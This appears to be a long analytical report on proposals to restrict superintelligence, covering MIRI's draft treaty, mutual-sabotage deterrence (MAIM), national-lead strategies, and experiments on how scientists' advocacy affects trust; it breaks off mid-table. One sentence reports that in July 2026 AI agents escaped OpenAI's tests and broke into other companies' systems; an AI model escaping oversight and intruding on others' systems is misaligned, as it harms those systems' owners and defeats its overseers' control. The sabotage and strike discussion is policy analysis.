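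Under the version for readers of the book, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members would normally enforce the limits first through trade restrictions, sanctions and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a program through cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force, even in a country that had not signed. The drafters defend such an attack as pre-emptive self-defense under the United Nations Charter. In the usual sense of the terms, it would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, since a country training an AI is not about to attack anyone.

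This clause goes further than Baruch's punishments in one respect. Baruch wanted the great powers to give up their veto over penalties, but the decision would still have been collective. Under MIRI's draft, a member could act alone if it had credible evidence. It could then stop a violator even if the council were deadlocked, but a government with bad intelligence, or with its own reasons to hurt a rival, could also start a war in the treaty's name.

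Other people who fear superintelligence have also questioned whether the plan has an end. In the LessWrong discussion of *New Report*, one participant replied to the complaint that it has no exit plan by saying that it sets up an international body that can change the rules. That lets the coalition relax the ban but doesn't provide a test for when it should.

MIRI's team admitted that they were not policymakers and did not know international law well. They say members of the House and Senate had asked them which laws would help. Such questions are a form of access, but no government has adopted the draft.

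### The attack on Sam Altman's house

On 10 April 2026 someone threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Officers found a manifesto that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, Wall Street Journal, 2026). Five days later a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. He left without violence and was not arrested.

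According to Yudkowsky, some people took the moment to argue that believing AI will cause extinction must lead to violence, and some even called any criticism of AI "stochastic terrorism." LeCun's 2023 warning now looked more plausible. The manifesto is good evidence that its writer wanted executives dead because of AI, but much weaker evidence that Yudkowsky's article or book gave him the idea, because by 2026 many people were predicting disaster and many more were angry about AI for other reasons. The report's other cases show that motives were mixed. Another man allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic's staff over something he said had been stolen, a grievance unrelated to extinction.

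A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had heard that the man charged over Altman's house was openly interested in violence, and that two activist groups, Stop AI and Pause AI, had rejected this. If this hearsay is right, the man had contact with the movement and ignored its rules.

In the essay, Yudkowsky mostly argued that such attacks cannot work. He wrote that if Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory he runs, Google would replace him, and that if the researcher about to make the next advance died, someone else would make a different advance a few months later. Yudkowsky also cited research that nonviolent movements succeed more often, and a commenter who had reviewed studies of protests was 80 percent confident that violent ones do not work. Another commenter disagreed on principle, arguing that people should not be expected to leave self-defense to the state when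 the state will not protect them.

That objection applies more to Yudkowsky's premise than to his policy. Telling people that a few companies will probably kill everyone gives some listeners a motive for violence, however clearly he adds that killing executives would be wrong and useless. But so does any warning about a deadly danger that people cause, and a rule against such warnings would have silenced the atomic scientists too. Yudkowsky's duty is to keep saying that violence is wrong, as he has done since 2023.

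### What governments have signed

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio, Bannon and Prince Harry were among the first to sign, and more than 100,000 people followed. The demand resembles Yudkowsky's, but the signers were private individuals and the statement does not provide for enforcement, so people could sign it without supporting air strikes. It appeared five weeks after the book, but the institute had already asked for a pause before Yudkowsky's 2023 article, and Hinton and Bengio had warned of extinction for years.

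Politicians also had other sources. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) describes how one employee of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, briefed more than 135 Canadian lawmakers from July 2025 onward. More than forty now publicly support the group's statement. Its leader, Andrea Miotti, asked governments to prohibit superintelligence instead of waiting for "another warning shot" (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). There had been plenty of warnings by then, including in July 2026, when AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI's tests broke into other companies' systems. Events like that probably did more to change officials' minds than any book.

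Yudkowsky says his words "plausibly" had one small effect on legislation. When the sponsors of a proposed American ban on new data centers asked what he thought of it, he replied that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from another country. They later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules, though they could have thought of it without him. The provision would enforce the ban through trade, a much milder measure than air strikes.

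Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further with a bill to ban superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill forbids. If so, the bill fails to draw a line that people can recognize before they cross it, a problem that also troubled biologists writing rules for mirror life.

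Governments have promised much less. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Oversight could reveal violations, but the framework does not exist yet, so it has no penalties.

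| Text | Who supports it | Bans superintelligence? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Private signers | Yes, until two conditions hold | None |
| MIRI's draft agreement, November 2025 | Its writers | Yes | Inspection, sanctions and, as a last resort, attack |
| Sanders's bill, 2026 | Its sponsors in Congress | Yes, under American law | Criminal law |
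| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | No | None |
| Guterres's call, November 2026 | The Secretary-General | No | Oversight, still to be designed |

Governments have signed only one of these texts, and it has no enforcement provisions. Yudkowsky can reasonably say that banning superintelligence is a far more respectable idea now than when reporters laughed at his prediction. But his distinctive contribution, the willingness to strike countries that refuse, appears only in his own institute's draft.

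### Strikes without a treaty

Armies have meanwhile begun to attack data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine for ordinary military reasons, as Hall (2026) reported in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones disabled three data centers run by Yandex, a large Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. These attacks show that data centers are easy to hit. They provide little evidence of whether a strike could hold back a country's AI program, because neither side was trying to do that.

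People in Washington who do not share Yudkowsky's aims have also raised the idea of striking data centers to stop an AI program. Mark (2026), in *A former Obama official is now talking about bombing Chinese data centers*, reposted an account of *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security. Stokes wants the United States to prepare options, up to military strikes, in case China reaches human-level AI first. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had called anyone who talked of arms races a fool and wanted the same ban to apply to both countries.

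## Sabotage and monopoly as strategies for AI

Yudkowsky wanted air strikes to enforce a worldwide ban on the most powerful AI. Other writers have proposed using threats or superior strength without banning the technology. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published on 5 March, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that rival states would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, and so stop any one of them from using AI to dominate the world. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind a widely signed 2023 statement that AI could cause human extinction. Eric Schmidt, once Google's chief executive, had chaired a US government commission on AI and national security. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares training data and had Pentagon contracts.

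Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei had argued in 2024 that the United States and its allies should build a lead in AI too large for any rival to challenge, a strategy closer to the atomic monopoly.

### How mutual sabotage would work

A state that alone possessed superintelligence might soon invent weapons that could defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, everyone might die. Hendrycks and colleagues reasoned that either outcome would put rivals in mortal danger, so rivals would not wait to see which one happened. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked first.

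A government would first have to find out what its rival was doing. The largest AI projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centers so big and hot that they are hard to put underground. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) added that security at most AI laboratories is lax enough for a well-funded spy agency to get in.

The government would then have to decide what it could not tolerate. Hendrycks's main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. He expects this to take months, which would give a rival time to notice and interfere. Data centers that only run consumer services would be left alone.

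If a rival crossed the line, the response would begin with covert operations to spoil its training runs. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest step gives the rival a chance to stop. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds assassinating AI researchers and setting off a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics across the United States. Delaney thinks China would be much less likely to take the harsher steps.

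For the threat to stay credible, each side would have to keep its cyberweapons ready and leave its own projects open to attack. Under this strategy, it would therefore be better to build data centers far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and not to fortify them so heavily that rivals become alarmed. Governments would discuss the limits and might later accept inspections.

Under MAIM, a country would sabotage its rival before the rival had harmed anyone, whereas in a nuclear standoff a country retaliates after an attack. The sabotage would therefore be preventive, although its proponents often call it preemptive. MAIM amounts to a permanent conditional threat among several states. It demands less than Russell's ultimatum did, because each state could keep its AI as long as it did not try to dominate.

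The three men denied that they were advocating attacks and distinguished their position from those of Yudkowsky and Aschenbrenner. They did recommend threats, however. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, which had also published Yudkowsky, they wrote that the United States must make clear that "any rival destabilizing AI project" would provoke retaliation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether MAIM was a forecast or a policy. A reply from the paper's side conceded that this "could have been clearer" and said MAIM was both, since states can already cripple one another's largest projects and should try to keep it that way.

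### Seeing the project and drawing the line

Jason Ross Arnold doubted that governments could monitor rivals' AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. His essay, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Chips and data centers are fairly easy to count, but progress also comes from new algorithms. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent much less than American developers, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Arnold also feared false alarms, such as American analysts mistaking a stockpile of chips for a bid for superintelligence when China was only building a national cloud service. He added that watching a project and stealing its secrets require much the same spying.

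Hendrycks and Khoja replied that poor visibility makes any race toward superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments will spy on each other anyway. But a government that has announced it will sabotage certain projects has more opportunities to act on a mistake, so the reply doesn't fully answer Arnold.

The line is also hard to draw. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, observes that a model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, and that the help AI gives researchers grows smoothly. A rival could therefore move toward full automation in steps too small to justify an attack, and the last stretch might take only days or weeks. Abecassis also argues that the plan is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win inspections but depends on a line that governments may not be able to monitor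 without them. He would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which is close to the ban that his institute wants.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered the complaint about speed by arguing that most forecasts allow months or years, and that a threat can work without an exact red line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently," and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But the same threat could also deter MAIM, since a cyberattack is among its first steps. Wildeford and Delaney cited the American policy as a reason China might never dare to begin.

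Developers could also train a model across many sites, hide the work underground, or rebuild after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would take so much time and money that a developer who tried it would fall behind. If developers could do this without falling behind, cyberattacks might no longer work, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that governments could then threaten each other only with missiles. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats threats of sabotage as a possible default among states, but a stable one only if each side can see and damage the other's projects.

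MAIM therefore depends on the speed of progress. If the last steps take days, nobody can respond in time, and if they take many years, the leader may never be far enough ahead to frighten anyone into an attack. The case for MAIM is strongest if an AI lead becomes decisive over months to a few years.

### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

A government tempted to race weighs what it could gain against what it could lose to sabotage. Let p be the chance that its project succeeds despite sabotage, G the gain if it does, and C the loss from sabotage beyond what the government would lose by stopping voluntarily. Racing is worthwhile when pG is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as p being greater than C/(G + C). With invented values of 100 for G and 10 for C, racing is worthwhile if the chance of success is more than about 9 percent.

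In an essay that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND gave a reason to think C is small. A government loses its program whether it stops work or a rival sabotages the program. If C is only 1, a 1 percent chance of success is enough to justify racing.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would make p very small. Developers who notice that someone has sabotaged a training run can go back to a saved copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Abecassis took part in exercises in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, and no attack halted development. Raising C would mean threatening more than the AI project, which would make the threat more like one of ordinary war. Still, a cautious government might not want to risk a huge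 investment even if the odds narrowly favored it.

According to *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player would want to change alone. That claim is too sweeping in this simple model. If sabotage is reliable and does enough harm, neither side gains by racing while the other stands ready to attack. But it is doubtful whether sabotage meets those conditions.

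Hendrycks and Khoja argued that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race, because sabotage would slow it down, force it to spend money on protection and expose its intentions. They expected, however, that no government would press on in practice. A delay is valuable only if people use it to negotiate or to make AI safer. Otherwise the attacker risks war and still faces the same danger later.

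They compared MAIM with the American attacks on Iran's nuclear program, which had begun three months earlier. The comparison has since become less favorable to MAIM, because inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the bombing. An attack on data centers might likewise drive the surviving work into hiding, and MAIM depends on each side seeing what the other is doing.

Delaney estimated the probability of the forecast, using China as the country that feels threatened. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. These are one researcher's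 guesses, but they show that a plan can probably fail even when each step is plausible.

### Vulnerable or protected

RAND's analysts were most worried that the threat would start a war. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He quotes his earlier essay with Rehman and Karl Mueller, which warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side would study the other's progress almost to the point of paranoia.

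Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. The two governments would promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and protect and disperse their data centers. He says the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM would make striking first the rule. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to deter conflict.

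These researchers disagree with Hendrycks mainly about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, uneven across fields, with years between a discovery and its military use, so no single moment would give one country mastery over the others. If he is right, leaving data centers exposed invites attacks for little benefit. But if AI that develops better AI can turn a short lead into an overwhelming one, well-protected data centers would leave other countries unable to stop a bid for dominance or a dangerous experiment. Mazarr's plan depends heavily on his forecast of gradual progress, and he concedes that leaders who believed otherwise might act rashly.

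### A lead for one country or alliance

Aschenbrenner had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, which fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak that he disputes. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that superintelligence might follow soon after. He thought a lead of a year or two could be militarily decisive. He expected the US government to take over AI development in a secret national project, and urged the laboratories to lock down their research immediately so that China could not steal it. He argued that a comfortable lead would also let the United States use some of that time for safety. Once it was clear that America would win, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for giving up the race.

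Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" that October in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, keep them from its adversaries and build powerful AI quickly. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the civilian benefits to a growing number of countries in return for their support. Eventually its remaining adversaries would find it better to accept the same bargain than to compete. In January 2025 he wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage," a line that Hendrycks and Khoja use against him.

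Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival would never accept that. They argued that a crash program to build superintelligence first would be too large to hide and would invite sabotage before it succeeded. Their objection is strong if the rival understands the stakes. Wildeford and Delaney were less sure that a rival would understand them, and noted that MAIM would mean giving up a chance to make the world more democratic.

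The Baruch Plan supports the objection, because Stalin kept building his bomb while the Americans were making their offer. Aschenbrenner's offer would come from a stronger position, since superintelligence might be able to disarm a country that refused. But that prospect also gives the other side more reason to act before the lead is secure.

| Proposal | Who has the most powerful AI | What restrains rivals |
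|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's ban | Nobody | Treaty, backed by air strikes |
| MAIM, from Hendrycks and colleagues | Several states, none far ahead | Threat of sabotage |
| Aschenbrenner's lead | The United States and allies | Speed and secrecy, then an offer |
| Amodei's entente | A coalition of democracies | Chip controls, military superiority and shared benefits |
| Mazarr's alternative | The United States and China | Protected data centers and mutual promises |

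Amodei has continued to support chip controls. At Davos in January 2026 he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. But an entente also requires trust in the democracies' own armed forces, and he soon came into conflict with the Pentagon, which objected to limits that Anthropic had placed on military use of its models. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) describes a public feud between Amodei and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. In July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by 1 September, then within a month told them to disregard the order for the time being. The National Security Agency kept using the products throughout.

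In September 2026 Amodei called on developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," as quoted in Millar's *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (2026). He feared that AI would advance faster than people's ability to control it. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call. Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) reports that Amodei also asked for cooperation between countries and more outside observers, and warned that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months.

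This is a marked change of emphasis from building powerful AI quickly, though not necessarily a reversal. Aschenbrenner had also wanted to use part of the American lead to work on safety. But a slowdown uses up the lead unless Chinese developers also slow down or chip controls hold them back, and in 2024 Amodei had hoped to make the lead permanent.

### What became of the authors and their ideas

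None of these men visibly suffered for his proposals. In June 2025, three months after Wang warned that a bid for superintelligence could provoke sabotage, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI for about $14 billion and hired him to run its AI work. His division, soon named Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying to build superintelligence. The move doesn't contradict the paper, which called for America to stay competitive, but it makes Wang an odd advocate of restraint. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund based on his forecasts, and by August 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal.

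Hendrycks continued to campaign from the Center for AI Safety. In September 2026 he attacked the ethics of people inside AI companies, arguing in *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) that some of them are utilitarians who imagine a universe full of blissful AI systems and might risk human extinction to bring it about.

The center's advocacy organization, CAIS Action Fund, urged policymakers to implement *Superintelligence Strategy*. No government is known to have adopted MAIM. The defense act that Congress passed in December 2025 created a Pentagon committee to study advanced AI, including adversaries' work on it. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described its members as senior Pentagon leaders. The committee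 could examine threats of sabotage, but Congress did not tell it to endorse them.

The idea of a lead in AI came closer to official policy. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. The United States had also been restricting China's access to advanced chips since 2022, so Amodei's entente partly described existing policy.

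MAIM has been most influential among think tanks, largely as a proposal to argue against. Mazarr called it probably the most widely discussed answer to instability on the way to superintelligence, and several of the alternatives began as criticisms of it. This influence can matter later, because officials in a crisis often turn to existing plans.

### Why the reception was milder

Critics called MAIM unstable or impractical, but they usually gave its authors credit. Arnold said they had started a necessary conversation, and even Abecassis, whose institute wants a ban, praised them for recognizing that states will not sit idle. *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, an article on the trade site Maginative, called the approach "drastic." People accused Yudkowsky of wanting to bomb data centers, but nobody seems to have accused Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang of it, although they also listed physical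 attacks.

The language of deterrence probably helped. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* remarked on the appeal of an acronym that recalled the Cold War, when most readers believed a policy of terrible threats had kept the peace. The three men also sounded more like analysts than advocates because they presented sabotage as something states would do anyway, whereas Yudkowsky had plainly told governments to be willing to destroy a data center.

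Their professional positions may have helped too. The Washington Examiner credited the concept to Schmidt, and the Daily Caller News Foundation called them leaders in its headline, *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*. Hendrycks, the only one who worked on AI safety full time, would probably have attracted less attention alone.

The reaction to Jacob Stokes's report on possible strikes against Chinese AI suggests that credentials are not enough to win such a proposal a favorable reception. Stokes was a former Obama administration official at a respected think tank, but he had also named the country to be attacked. In September 2026, the headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) emphasized the strikes, and WinFuture's German headline, *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), called the idea crazy. Two headlines from popular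 technology sites are thin evidence, but they fit the view that wording matters more than credentials.

The proposals also differed in substance. Yudkowsky asked American companies to shut down their largest projects and predicted that everyone would otherwise die. Reporters at the White House laughed at the prediction. *Superintelligence Strategy* told Americans to make more chips and stay ahead. It asked for sacrifices mainly from rivals, so few people in Washington had anything to lose by taking it seriously. By 2025 officials had also heard two more years of warnings about AI. Given these differences, nobody can tell how much of the milder reception was due to Schmidt's name or the Cold War vocabulary.

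## Experiments on scientists who take political positions

The historical cases, like *Superintelligence Strategy* and Yudkowsky's article, differ from one another in too many ways for a comparison to show how much the advocacy itself harmed the advocates. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to read versions of a statement that differ in one respect. Since 2014, researchers have used such experiments to test how people respond to scientists who call for particular policies and to a scientific journal that backed a politician. Others have tested whether extreme activists help or harm the moderates on their own side.

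### Dr. Wilson's opinions

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed American adults a short biography of a fictional scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts in which he promoted an interview he had given. In some versions he was a climate scientist and in others a television station's chief meteorologist, according to IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change*. In the most neutral post, Wilson reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million. In others he urged action without saying what kind, or called for limits on emissions from coal-fired power plants, or for more nuclear plants.

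Kotcher's team published the results in 2017, and a co-author summarized them in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Wilson's credibility did not noticeably fall when he urged action or limits on coal plants, and neither did the credibility of scientists in general. Wilson's fell only when he called for nuclear plants, and then "only slightly," according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. Kotcher's team thought this might mean that the subject of the advocacy matters more than the act of advocating.

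The experiment could have missed minor damage. It had 1,235 participants, or about 200 for each post, according to The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*. Groups that small would probably not reveal a fall of a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread). Wilson's advocacy was also mild. Participants rated all his statements as more scientific than political, and he took no part in a protest or a party's campaign. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned that they should "not be mistaken as a green light," according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

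Several of the same researchers tested proposals closer to coercion in their next study. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) had 2,453 American adults read a newspaper article by Dr. Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the danger. A second added a mild proposal, such as a law requiring signs about hand washing, and a third proposed something more controversial, which for flu was a law requiring every American to get an annual flu shot. Participants then rated Wilson on nine qualities, including honesty and competence, on an eight-point scale.

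Readers of the flu-shot article rated the scientist 0.38 points lower than people who had read only about the danger of flu. But the controversial proposal about severe weather raised his rating by 0.26 points, and those about marijuana and climate change made no significant difference. These figures come from *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019), which fixed errors in the data without changing the conclusions. The rating scale also had eight buttons but labels from 1 to 7, a mistake they could not fix.

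Controversy alone doesn't explain the pattern, because participants found the climate proposal almost as controversial as compulsory flu shots, yet it did not lower Wilson's rating. Beliefs about his motives may explain more. Those who read the flu-shot article were less inclined to think that he wanted to inform or serve the public, and more inclined to think that his political views motivated him. For the flu articles, the belief about his motives most strongly associated with higher credibility was that he wanted to serve the public. Beall and colleagues measured these beliefs but did not vary them, so people may instead have distrusted Wilson first and doubted his motives afterwards.

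### A journal endorses a candidate

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how learning about the endorsement affected the journal's reputation. In the summer of 2021 he recruited 4,260 American adults and told half about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design. His analysis covered the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump.

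Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement rated *Nature* 0.85 standard deviations lower for being well informed and 0.63 lower for being unbiased. When Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants, 37 percent of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked to see *Nature*'s, and the share was about 14 percentage points lower among those who knew about the endorsement. The endorsement raised Biden supporters' trust in the journal only slightly, and there was little sign that it changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

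Some of the distrust seemed to spread to American scientists in general, with Trump supporters' trust in them falling by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalyzed the data in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* and confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence for this wider effect.

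Zhang reconciles his result with Kotcher's using a scale proposed by Donner, on which advocacy increases as a scientist relies more on value judgments. Supporting a policy is lower on the scale than telling people how to vote, so it should reduce trust less. A simpler explanation is that people lose trust in a source who sides with the other party. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a scientist who calls for an attack on another country. Under Donner's scale, the scientist should lose a lot of trust, because the call is an extreme value judgment. If party loyalty matters more, the loss would depend on whether voters associated the attack with one party.

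Surprise also mattered. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure that *Nature* had made one. A scientist with a reputation for caution may therefore lose much more trust by stating a drastic opinion than one already known for such opinions.

### What people want scientists to do

Experiments of this kind mostly use American participants. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people conducted between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average was low. People rated scientists highest for competence and lowest for openness to other people's views.

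Only 23 percent of respondents disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies. Roughly a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed with such statements, so about half agreed. Right-leaning and conservative people were less willing to see scientists involved in policymaking, and people who already trusted scientists were more willing. But Cologna and colleagues did not name a policy in their questions, and the flu-shot experiment suggests that people can approve of advocacy in general and still rate a scientist lower for a proposal they dislike. The survey also did not ask separately about physicists, biologists or AI researchers.

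Of four possible goals for research, people gave defense and military technology the lowest priority, and they tended to think that science already gave it too much. Those who thought so trusted scientists less. Opinion varied widely between countries, from an average of 1.88 out of 5 in Uruguay to 4.07 in the Democratic Republic of Congo, so a physicist who recommends a military strike might start with an advantage or a disadvantage depending on the country.

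In an emergency, public support for basing policy on science can rise while support for scientists' involvement in politics falls. *An anchor in troubled times* reports that in German surveys, the share of people who thought political decisions should rest on science rose from 56 percent in September 2019 to 81 percent in April 2020, early in the pandemic. Over the same period, more people agreed that it was not up to scientists to get involved in politics. The 2019 question was about climate change and the later one about the coronavirus, so the subject may account for part of the change. The two views are compatible, since people may want politicians to consult experts without wanting experts to campaign.

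Scientists' own opinions of colleagues who campaign are harder to measure. Messling, Lu and van Eck, in *Advocacy defending science or destroying it*, interviewed 47 climate scientists as growing numbers were joining civil disobedience. Some worried that advocacy compromises impartiality and invites accusations that scientists abuse their authority. Others thought that warning the public was a duty and a way of defending science's credibility. The interviews cannot show whether anyone lost a colleague's respect or a grant by speaking out.

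### Extreme allies and moderate ones

One reader of Yudkowsky's article thought it might help moderates through a radical flank effect. The effect is positive when extremists make moderates look reasonable by contrast, and negative when people blame moderates by association.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, used invented groups to test how a radical group affects support for a moderate one. In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group whose aims and methods varied, and then about a moderate group whose description never changed. The first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. In some versions its members marched peacefully, and in others they blocked traffic, threw animal blood on delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence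 against farmers. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, applied the same design to climate change, and the radical tactics included throwing stones at the cars of oil company employees.

When the other group used extreme methods, support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and from 69 to 73 out of 100 in the second. People supported the moderates more because they saw them as less radical and identified with them more. Republicans and Democrats reacted the same way, and support for the wider cause did not fall.

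Extreme aims, such as a demand to end all meat eating or all use of fossil fuels within a year, did not significantly change support for the moderate group, but they sharply reduced support for the group that made the demand. In the animal rights experiment, that group's support fell from 4.46 to 2.53 because of its aims, about twice as much as it fell because of its methods.

Someone who publishes an article demanding a worldwide ban makes a radical demand by ordinary means. If these results apply, the author loses support and moderate colleagues gain none. But neither radical demand in the experiments involved killing anyone, and Simpson and colleagues classed advocating violence as a method rather than an aim. Readers might therefore react to a call for air strikes as participants reacted to the stone-throwing, which could benefit moderates.

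The researchers acknowledge that their design also favored a positive effect, because participants read about the two groups one right after the other. Over a longer time, or with opponents insisting that the groups were really one, people might remember only that both belonged to the same movement. The second experiment gave a hint of this. Extreme methods made people think others approved of the moderates, and after the researchers allowed for that, the remaining effect on support was negative.

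Other experiments give mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave participants an invented newspaper article about a protest. The presence of radicals increased support for the moderates among 485 participants in Britain, but only reduced support for the radicals among 455 in the United States. People who sympathized with the cause reacted more strongly. *Activist's Dilemma*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes six experiments by a team including Willer and Feinberg in which extreme protest made people identify less with the movement. Two studies in Australia and Britain, reported in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), found that such protests can turn people against the activists, but found no evidence that they reduce support for the wider movement.

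The best evidence from a real campaign comes from London, where the group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25 motorway in November 2022. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went together with greater support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, within two weeks. This was not a randomized experiment, and a United Nations climate conference was meeting at the same time, so people who followed the news more closely that month might have heard more about the protesters and grown fonder of environmental groups for separate reasons.

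Converting the results to standard deviations makes the experiments roughly comparable. The figures for Beall and colleagues and for Simpson and colleagues are approximate conversions from the published results.

| Study | What people read | Whose standing changed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beall and colleagues | Scientist wants compulsory flu shots | The scientist | −0.27 |
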